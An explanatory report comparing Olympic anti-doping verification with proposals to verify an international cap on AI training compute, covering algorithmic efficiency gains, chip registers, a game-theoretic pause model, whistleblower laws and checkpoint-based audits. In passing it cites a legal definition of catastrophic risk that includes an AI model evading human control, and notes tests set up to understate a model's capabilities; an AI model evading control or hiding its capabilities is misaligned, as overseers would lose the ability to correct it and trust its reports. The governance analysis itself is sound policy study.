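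These deadlines are far shorter than those in sport, where four Russian rowers waited five years between charge and decision. But the Council acts by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member take protective action on credible evidence, which the Council reviews afterwards. The main deterrent is therefore the action a rival might take. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so a government might doubt that a rival would launch one over a modest breach. Making an accusation also carries a risk, because the accuser may have to reveal how its intelligence services learned of the site.

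A country could also leave the agreement. The draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. He worries that a country outside the agreement might start building a data centre large enough to match the members, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. Finke also assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may do little to restrain a state, however. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on developing nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

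### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a certain ability takes *C*₀ FLOP to train today, then after *t* years it will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *k*^(−*t*)

Here *k* is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. With a *k* of 3, an ability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP two years from now.

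Nobody knows *k* at all precisely. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. The low end comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and the high end from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability scores. Its average depends on subjective weights for the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

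The falling price of AI does not measure *k*, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study that tried to remove both effects from price data and estimated *k* at about 3.

Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that at a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, which gives a *k* of about 1.9. But 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's cap, so this is weak evidence about training runs near the cap.

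Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The formula shows how long the draft's two thresholds would keep it out of reach.

| Efficiency gain per year (*k*) | Years until it fits under the ban (10^24) | Years until it needs no approval (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A cap that has become too high is a different problem from the detection lag in sport, because inspectors could measure every training run correctly and still allow a dangerous model.

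The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower after that would require the Council's agreement. Tests of models trained with approval would give some warning that the thresholds were too high, though the warning might come late because progress is uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

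Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce. If *k* is 3, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years, and a site of that size is hard to recognise from a satellite. If *k* is 10, the run will need only 1,000 chips in one year. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail.

The draft's ban on research is meant to keep *k* close to 1. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. They concede that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be harder to notice. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit alone, so how long the cap stays useful depends heavily on the research ban,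 which is harder to verify than the cap.

### If the host state supplies the count

Each government would compile its own register of chips, just as Russia's national laboratory reported the test results of Russian athletes. A government that wanted to run a secret project could leave a site's chips off the register. Inspectors at the declared sites would see nothing wrong, because all the work there could be legitimate.

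Foreign inspectors would have a check that was missing in Russia. Most AI chips pass through a few companies that keep sales records, so an outsider can estimate how many a country should have:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips declared − chips destroyed

If records show that a country received 2 million chips, but it declares only 1.9 million and proves that it destroyed 50,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 50,000. Even a secret government project would probably have bought its chips through channels that left a record.

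Smuggling makes the first number in this calculation unreliable. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They do not explain how they arrived at the range. Its width of 900,000 chips is 18 times the 50,000 in the example, so a hidden stock of that size could easily go unnoticed. Smuggled chips may be spread over many sites and used for ordinary commercial work, but 100,000 of them in one place could reach MIRI's cap in about three hours.

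China also makes some AI chips. The draft would extend foreign monitoring to those factories and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. This could work for chips made after the agreement began, but for older ones, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records or their own intelligence gathering.

National intelligence services give this agreement a major advantage over sport. The United States and China both have satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and each has a strong interest in catching the other cheating. Scher and colleagues think these services could probably track data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. The draft forbids members to interfere with this monitoring and has both countries verify compliance independently. A government that falsified its register would therefore have to deceive a rival's intelligence services as well as the inspectors.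 This makes a very large site unlikely to stay secret for long, but it offers much less assurance about a site with 1,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. For this, the draft relies mostly on intelligence and challenge inspections, and each country could veto the inspections.

### Who would pay and who would judge

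The members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it. They would also set its budget, appoint and dismiss its director, and hold a veto over its decisions, which would give the two countries with the most to hide control of the organisation that inspects them.

WADA has cut research since the United States withheld dues worth about 8% of the agency's annual budget. If the United States and China split the cost of the technical body equally, either could halve the body's budget by withholding its share. The draft sets no specific penalty for not paying.

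The two powers would depend less on the technical body than WADA's members depend on WADA, because both would receive all of its data and could compare it with their own intelligence. Either could disagree with the body's verdict and still know a good deal about what the other was doing.

Other countries could raise concerns and request inspections, but they would have no vote on the Council unless its members admitted them. Most could not check the technical body's conclusions with their own satellites. A smaller state would have to accept restrictions on its chips on the word of two rivals that might prefer to settle a dispute between themselves. The draft's defence is that no agreement can work without both powers, and that a body with fewer members can act faster.

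### How long cooperation could last

Even a well-run agreement may become harder to sustain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Gan assumes a complete pause rather than a compute cap, but both depend on discovering a secret project in time.

In his main example, one country is six months ahead when both pause. If the follower secretly resumed at once, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source fades as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret project that started later could catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year into the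 pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

The leader has to discover the project within that time, *w*, and resume its own work. If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret without being caught. A country that is caught ends up in the race. Secret advance stops being worthwhile when

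2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, or a 32% chance of discovery in time, so *m* has to rise as *w* shrinks. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. Together, these limits require *w* to be at least 6.9 months. It falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

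| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, relies only on its own research, and is still six months behind | Never starts |
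| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

The exact month means little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and it leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in. The period in which the leader's own cheating could be discovered is fixed at 12 months. If that period shrinks as well, and a leader's breakout counts as decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation ends after 12.4 months. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the example would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

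A pause that lets chips accumulate makes a later breach quicker, even if the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. MIRI's draft could slow this accumulation by letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The mechanism is more convincing than the date Gan calculates, which depends more on the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring than on the other inputs he varied.

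A 32% chance of discovery is several times a doping athlete's chance of being sanctioned in a given year, which is roughly one in twenty. It is enough to deter cheating in the model, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Scher and colleagues believe a single success could lead to human extinction, so they would need a much higher chance of discovery. Keeping a secret project's chance of success below 10% at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country in the example is willing to pay for.

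## Olympic retests: catching dopers years later

The IOC has stored the samples from every Olympics since the 2004 Games in Athens. More summer Olympic medallists have lost their medals because of retests of these samples than because of tests during the Games. Most of the medallists caught by retests had taken steroids and stopped early enough to pass the first test.

### Steroid traces that last for weeks

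The body breaks steroids down into compounds called metabolites, which leave in the urine. Laboratories used to look for metabolites that disappear within days. Researchers then found others that linger at very low concentrations, and more sensitive instruments let laboratories measure them. As a result, several steroids became detectable for weeks or months after use instead of days.

An athlete who stopped taking a steroid three weeks before the Games would pass a test that detects use within the past ten days but fail one that detects it within the past two months. The urine already contains the long-lasting trace that the second test detects, so a stored sample that passed the first test can fail the second years later.

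Such traces became known for metandienone in 2006, for dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT) in 2012, and for oxandrolone and stanozolol in 2013, according to research cited in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* by Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues. Rodchenkov co-wrote the 2012 paper on DHCMT, the steroid in East Germany's Oral-Turinabol tablets.

USADA had already shown with THG that old samples could expose a new drug. The first Olympic retests were for CERA, a longer-acting relative of EPO. WADA, the drug industry and the Lausanne laboratory had worked on a test before CERA reached the market. Six months after the 2008 Beijing Games, the IOC had all the stored blood serum retested. Six athletes tested positive, and the IOC sanctioned five of them, including the 1,500-metre champion Rashid Ramzi.

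The IOC began using the new steroid methods on a few Athens samples in 2012, and retests from those Games eventually produced five violations. It ran a much larger retesting effort before the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro, to keep out athletes who had cheated in Beijing or London. For this reason, it concentrated on successful athletes in high-risk sports and countries. It did not publish its selection plan, because dopers could have used it.

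### Beijing, London and Rio

The sources give different totals for Beijing sanctions mainly because they counted at different times. The IOC (2017) listed 62 on 24 March 2017, five from the 2009 retests and 57 from the 2016 retests. By 18 August the total was 65, according to the German Sport University Cologne. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues also count 65 using data up to July 2020, so that is the best final figure.

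For London, they count 72 athletes and 28 withdrawn medals. The ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, published after the programme closed, gives 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 | Rio 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 | 4,480 urine samples planned |
| Medals lost to violations found during the Games | 4 | 2 | Not in the medal study |
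| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 | No count found |
| Retest cases | 65 violations | 73 violations | 11 positives |
| Medals withdrawn after retests | 43 | 31 | At most 2 |

*The Beijing medal count and the second row come from Kolliari-Turner and colleagues, who count a team medal once.*

The Rio total comes from a series of announcements. The ITA reported one positive in March 2024, two in July 2024 and seven in January 2026, which it said brought the programme "to near completion" with ten cases. On 27 March, the ITA (2026) added an eleventh case, that of an Egyptian weightlifter who had finished fifth. There appear to have been no more positives before the deadline that summer. Two of the eleven athletes had won medals.

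Retests found fewer violations per sample as the programme grew. By March 2017 the IOC had selected 492 London samples for retesting and sanctioned 40 athletes, about one for every 12 samples. The finished London programme found one violation for every 37 samples. Some cases from the first batch were still open in March 2017, so the real drop was probably steeper. One would expect this drop if the IOC retested the riskiest samples first.

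Two steroids, DHCMT and stanozolol, accounted for 100 and 50 of the 191 banned substances that laboratories found in retests of samples from Athens, Beijing and London. Weightlifters and track and field athletes made up 126 of the 142 athletes caught. The new methods exposed steroids, so they were most useful in sports where athletes relied on them. They were unlikely to catch a cyclist who had received a transfusion of his own blood in 2008, so these figures don't show that other sports were clean.

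### Why Rio yielded fewer positives

The best explanation is that the Rio laboratory could use a newer steroid test from the start, as the ITA (2023) pointed out when it launched the Rio retests. That test was introduced after the London Games and produced most of the London cases. An athlete with long-lasting steroid traces could therefore have failed in 2016, and one who knew about the test could have stopped taking steroids earlier. Later retests could find only what further improvements had made detectable.

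The ITA (2026) attributes most of the seven positives announced in January to new methods and greater sensitivity to new steroid metabolites. One of the seven was for DHCMT, the most common drug in the earlier retests.

The athletes competing in Rio were also different. The weightlifting federation barred Russia's team shortly before the Games, partly because of the Beijing and London retests (CAS, 2016). Russians made up 41 of the 142 athletes caught by retests of the three earlier Games, more than any other nationality. The IOC's retests may therefore have reduced doping in Rio partly by keeping likely dopers away.

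Poor testing in Rio could also have lowered the number by leaving fewer samples to retest. Officials missed their testing target because of problems such as untrained staff and unclear information about athletes' whereabouts, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA Independent Observer report highlights anti-doping deficiencies in Rio Olympic Games*. Without knowing how many samples the ITA retested, we can't tell whether the positive rate fell or the ITA retested fewer samples.

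Eleven positives are therefore weak evidence that fewer athletes doped in Rio. Some athletes may have switched to drugs or methods that laboratories still can't detect, which retests would also miss.

### Medals lost between 1968 and 2012

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues collected every known doping violation that affected a summer Olympic medal from 1968 to 2012, and counted 134 affected medals. Officials identified the violation at the time of the Games in only 35 cases (26%). Of the other 99, 76 were found through retests and 23 involved violations that took place before the Games but emerged later.

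The 74% figure understates how much recent Games depended on later evidence, because the IOC did not keep samples from before 2004 for retesting. From 2004 to 2012, officials found only 14 of 105 violations at the time, so 87% emerged later. In Beijing and London together, they found six at the time and 84 afterwards.

No athlete tested positive at the 1980 Moscow Olympics, but a later unofficial analysis suggested that about 20% of the tested athletes had probably used testosterone, for which there was no test at the time. The analysis came too late to affect any result.

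The 76 medal losses from retests were announced an average of 6.8 years after the Games, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Part of that delay was the IOC's choice. The method for detecting DHCMT appeared in 2012, but the IOC did not begin planning its large programme until August 2015. It explained that each bottle holds limited urine, so it prefers to wait for new tests unless it has a good reason to use some of the urine earlier. In 2017 it still hoped for better tests for EPO and blood transfusions before the London deadline.

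Waiting also had a drawback. At least seven athletes on the IOC's March 2017 list had positive retests from both Beijing and London. One of them, the Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilin, won gold at both Games and lost both medals in November 2016. Retesting the Beijing samples earlier might have kept some of the seven out of London, although not all the necessary methods existed by then.

The ITA tried to reduce this problem for Rio by first retesting athletes who were still competing, so that it could finish those tests before the 2024 Paris Games. It left the rest for 2025.

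### The ten-year limit

Anti-doping bodies had eight years to bring a case from a stored sample until the 2015 Code extended the limit to ten. The London samples fell under the old rule, so their retests ended in 2020, while the ITA had until the summer of 2026 to retest those from Rio. A steroid trace discovered in 2021 could therefore help convict an athlete from Rio but not one from London who had taken the same drug.

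Cases can continue after the deadline. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and the anti-doping division of CAS disqualified him on 18 September 2026, as the ITA reported in October. He had finished fifteenth, so the decision did not affect any medals.

Doping cases from the men's 77-kilogram weightlifting event at the 2016 Rio Olympics were still being decided in 2025. Nijat Rahimov of Kazakhstan won the event with a world record, and the bronze medallist, Mohamed Mahmoud of Egypt, publicly doubted him. NBC Sports reports that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) later found Rahimov guilty of "four urine substitutions" and stripped him of the gold. In July 2024, retests of samples from Mahmoud himself and from Alexandru Spac of Moldova, who had come fifth, were positive, according to ABC News' *Two weightlifters from 2016 Rio Olympics notified of adverse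 findings*. CAS disqualified Spac in May 2025.

Storage also costs money. The IOC approved up to $5 million for ten years' storage of samples taken before the Tokyo Olympics. Long-term storage is not standard at continental championships, and the federations have to pay for it themselves. Athletes there are less likely to be retested later, even if the laboratory's first analysis is just as good.

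### What a late medal cannot restore

The IOC withdrew 31 medals from the London Games but reallocated 46. Disqualifying a gold medallist can change three other results, because the silver medallist can move up to gold, the bronze medallist to silver and the fourth-placed athlete to bronze.

The new medallists often have to wait longer still. The IOC does not reallocate a medal until every appeal has ended, and then decides case by case. Dopers don't always return their medals, so the IOC keeps blank ones in stock. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention an athlete who received his gold medal nine years late, in an airport food court, from an official of his national Olympic committee. Since 2018 the IOC has offered six settings for presenting reallocated medals, including the next Olympics and a private ceremony.

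A better ceremony doesn't replace the one the athlete missed. The IOC also can't easily recover the money that a medal brings, since a sponsor who paid the wrong athlete in 2012 is unlikely to pay the right one in 2020. Retests correct results that were already wrong and would have stayed wrong without stored samples. Critics quoted in the medal study therefore overstate the problem when they say that retests turn live sport into "meaningless spectacles" because nobody knows for up to ten years who really won. But they are right that correcting the results restores only part of what the cheated athletes lost.

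### Do stored samples deter doping?

Athletes have known since 2004 that their samples could be tested again, and two Beijing medallists lost their medals after retests in 2009. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues count 28 medallists from the 2012 London Games whom retests still caught. Some researchers conclude that storing samples deters few athletes.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many athletes would have doped in London without the threat of retests. The athletes who did dope had seen only a handful of retest cases, most of them for CERA, and had little reason to expect that later tests could detect a steroid they had stopped taking weeks before giving a sample. The mass disqualifications of 2016 made the threat much more credible, but most of them came after Rio, so the Tokyo and Paris Games are a fairer test of deterrence. The ITA collected 6,130 samples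 in Paris and initially reported five violations, but it can retest those samples until 2034.

Because data are lacking, *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer simulation in which athletes compete for prize money and decide each year whether to dope. Of the simulated athletes, 40% weigh the benefits of doping against the drawbacks, 30% follow the people around them, 20% refuse on moral grounds and 10% may dope by mistake.

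After each simulated competition, testers take samples from the top three athletes and seven others chosen at random. An ordinary test catches a doper 20% of the time. A retest catches 20% of dopers if the sample has been stored for two periods, 30% after four and 40% after eight. Anyone caught is banned for four periods. The researchers varied the number of samples retested from two to ten and the storage time from two to eight periods, and ran the simulation 20,000 times.

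They then fitted two equations to the results, both in per cent:

share who dope = 44.78 − 0.38√*n* − 0.62√*t*

share caught = −1.09 + 0.66√*n* + 0.41√*t*

Here *n* is the number of samples retested and *t* is the number of periods in storage. Because of the square roots, each additional sample or period has a smaller effect than the one before.

| Samples retested | Periods stored | Share who dope | Share caught |
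|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 43.4% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 4 | 42.8% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 8 | 41.8% | 2.16% |

Going from the least storage to the most raises the share caught about fivefold but lowers doping by only 1.5 percentage points. Westmattelmann and colleagues emphasise that both effects are statistically significant, but with 20,000 runs even a very small effect can be.

The equation for doping explains only 9.5% of the variation between runs, so most of the variation in how many athletes doped had nothing to do with retests. The equation also conflicts with the same paper's baseline run, which used four samples and four periods. In that run 26.15% of athletes doped, but the equation gives 42.8% for the same settings. The gap of more than 16 percentage points is about ten times the largest effect that the equation attributes to storage. The equation for the share caught is much closer, giving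 1.05% compared with 0.95% in the baseline run.

The simulation is therefore more convincing on detection than on deterrence. Even the direction of the deterrent effect depends partly on the simulation's assumptions, since the researchers programmed many of the simulated athletes to respond to the risk of punishment. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, 146 elite athletes rated retests as only moderately effective, partly because nobody can give back the moment of victory.

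### More certain but slower punishment

Storage raises the certainty of punishment and lowers its speed. An athlete who passes the test at the Games may still fail a retest, but the penalty will arrive years after the prize money. The formula for the expected cost of doping can include both chances:

expected cost = *S* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ × *d*)

Here *S* is the loss from punishment, *p*₁ is the chance of being caught at the Games, *p*₂ is the additional chance of being caught by a retest, and *d* is the discount for delay. Suppose *p*₁ is 5%, *p*₂ is 20%, and an athlete cares 20% less about a loss for each year it is delayed. After seven years, *d* is 0.8^7, or about 0.21. The retest makes the athlete five times as likely to be caught, but it raises the expected loss only from 5% of *S* to about 9% (0.05 + 0.20 × 0.21).

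The same calculation applies to waiting for a better test. Storing a sample for three more years multiplies *d* by 0.8^3, or about 0.51, so to deter doping equally well, the later retest must be nearly twice as likely as the earlier one to catch the athlete.

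## Insiders and stored records as evidence against AI developers

An AI developer that broke a limit on compute or capability would leave evidence in its staff's memories and its computer records. Both can outlast the breach, as a teammate's memory or a frozen urine sample does in sport. Some laws already protect AI staff who speak up. Plans to keep training records that an outsider could check have mostly not been put into practice.

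### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires the largest of them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not mislead anyone about those risks, though it does not cap what any of them build. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities is protected from retaliation.

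Fewer people can safely report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

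Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report, according to the retaliation section published on FindLaw.

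The EU's AI Office takes reports through a secure online inbox, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can use it to send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. They should get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's law against retaliation against whistleblowers was due to cover reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The Commission began enforcing the Act the same day, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

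In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Under the bill (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive that right. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

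| | California's SB 53 | EU reporting channel | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In use | Proposed |
| Who can report | Employees, but only safety staff for dangers that break no law | People with a professional connection to a provider | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of law, catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
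| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, the company | EU AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the company |

If a compute cap became federal law, the bill would protect any worker in the last column who reported a training run that exceeded it. But it would not protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law.

Neither American text clearly protects researchers who test a company's models while working for an independent organisation, though they would be among the best witnesses to a breach of a capability limit. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that these researchers might see a company report only its favourable results, or set up a test so that it understates what a model can do.

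Employees may also stay quiet to avoid losing money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the federal bill would treat taking back equity as retaliation. They also want to penalise companies for imposing such agreements, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, already can. An employee who doesn't know that an agreement is unenforceable may obey it.

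California's fine for retaliating against an employee is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

### A warning is not evidence of a breach

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

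David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

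Both men had seen the work from inside, and Hubinger's agreement makes Coxon's warning even more credible. But an inspector cannot tell from a complaint about culture which rule a company has broken. Neither company was under a binding limit on compute or capability, so there was no breach of one to report. Evidence of such a breach would have to identify the training run, its date, the compute it used and the limit it exceeded, preferably with a document that someone else could check.

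Inspectors can still use a warning to decide whom to interview. Under a compute cap, they would want to interview pretraining staff such as Coxon, who are likely to know how large the training runs are. Under a capability limit, Robinson, who wrote the safety reports, might know more. Someone in Robinson's role would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53, while a pretraining researcher might not.

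SB 53 also protects reports to officials and managers, but not social media posts or magazine essays. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The Russian doping case is a good argument for this, since the Stepanovs went to a broadcaster after warning WADA for years without result.

### Interviews, auditors and rewards

Inspectors would need insiders most if an agreement banned research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing for about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Scher was the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, which includes a ban on research.

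Scher lists 28 ways to verify such a ban and puts whistleblowers first for secret projects. They would have anonymous channels and a strong reason to use them. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In sport, the main reward for informants is a shorter ban.

Offering informants a share of the penalty would work better against a company than against a government, because there may be nothing to collect from a government. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families, which would matter more to someone working on a secret state project.

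Inspectors would also interview researchers with the relevant skills and ask whether they had done banned work since the rules took effect. The researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to describe it in front of that government's officials. Lie detectors would add little because, although American intelligence agencies use them, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

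Known AI companies would have full-time auditors on site, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions might also have to regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. Scher expects these statements to fail against a highly competent adversary, but they would at least make it harder for signatories to claim later that they hadn't known the rules.

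If a tip or an interview raised suspicion, inspectors could seek a warrant to search offices and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search has a good chance of finding something. An international judge might approve the warrant, so that a government couldn't protect its own project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that a state cannot refuse, but no state has ever requested one.

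Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best way to find secret projects, and automated checks of code and AI use to work best at declared companies. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify overall.

### The chance that an insider reports

Suppose that each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year and decides independently of the others. With *n* insiders,

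chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^*n*

With 200 insiders the chance is about 87%, and with 20 it is about 18%. Nobody has measured the 1%, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how much project size matters.

Russia is a hard test of the assumption that insiders act independently. Over 1,000 athletes took part in the cover-up or benefited from it. If each had known enough to report it, the formula would put the chance of a year without a report at about 0.004%. WADA did hear from insiders in 2010 and 2012, which fits the formula's prediction that somebody would probably speak. But two early reports are few for so large a group, and many insiders had the same reasons to stay silent: they feared the same officials, depended on the same system for their income and could see what happened to people who complained.

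Suppose instead that the insiders in the example share the same fear. There is an 80% chance that conditions are so threatening that nobody reports, and a 20% chance that each insider reports with a probability of 5%. The average insider still has a 1% chance of reporting.

| Insiders | Independent decisions | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 13% |
| 200 | 87% | 20% |

When insiders share the same fear, a project can grow from 20 people to 200 without becoming much more likely to leak. A company whose staff can easily find work elsewhere is probably closer to the middle column, and a secret military project to the last one. So an offer of asylum could raise the chance of a leak more than adding another hundred insiders would.

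A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. If only one report in five leads to an investigation, each insider's chance of prompting one falls to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of 200 independent insiders does so drops from 87% to 33%. When the first Russian report arrived, WADA had no investigator and no clear power to investigate. The EU's deadline for giving informants feedback is a modest safeguard, because those who hear nothing by then know to try elsewhere.

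Automated research could remove many insiders. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development and expects AI systems to do a large share, perhaps all, of the work by the time an agreement takes effect. If AI agents let 20 people do the work of 200, the chance of a report falls from 87% to 18%, even if everyone decides independently. People would still have to build the data centre, supply its power and guard it, but they might not know what its chips were doing.

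Automation can also leave records for inspectors to examine. AI agents work through written instructions, code and outputs that a developer can store, and searching those files raises fewer legal objections than monitoring employees. At a declared company, such records could make up for some of the witnesses lost to automation, but at a secret site inspectors would have neither records nor witnesses.

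### Records that can be checked later

Scher's proposal would require high-risk organisations to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of what their chips computed, and to show inspectors selected records on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than resident auditors, but the evidence would be weaker because the inspected company writes the records itself.

The records would be easier to test if developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. An inspector could load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The same calculation can give slightly different results on AI chips, so the parties would have to agree on how close a match to accept.

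The inspector would not need to repeat the whole run. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the intervals between checkpoints and the inspector reruns *m* of them at random,

chance of finding a false interval = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the records for 5% of them are false. Rerunning 60 intervals would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, and would use 6% of the original compute. If only one record were false, the chance would be 6%, but a developer could not hide much training compute in a thousandth of a run.

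Inspectors may also want to know what data a model learned from. Scher cites a 2023 proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud for verifying that a developer trained a model on particular data, but says the methods need more research before inspectors could use them.

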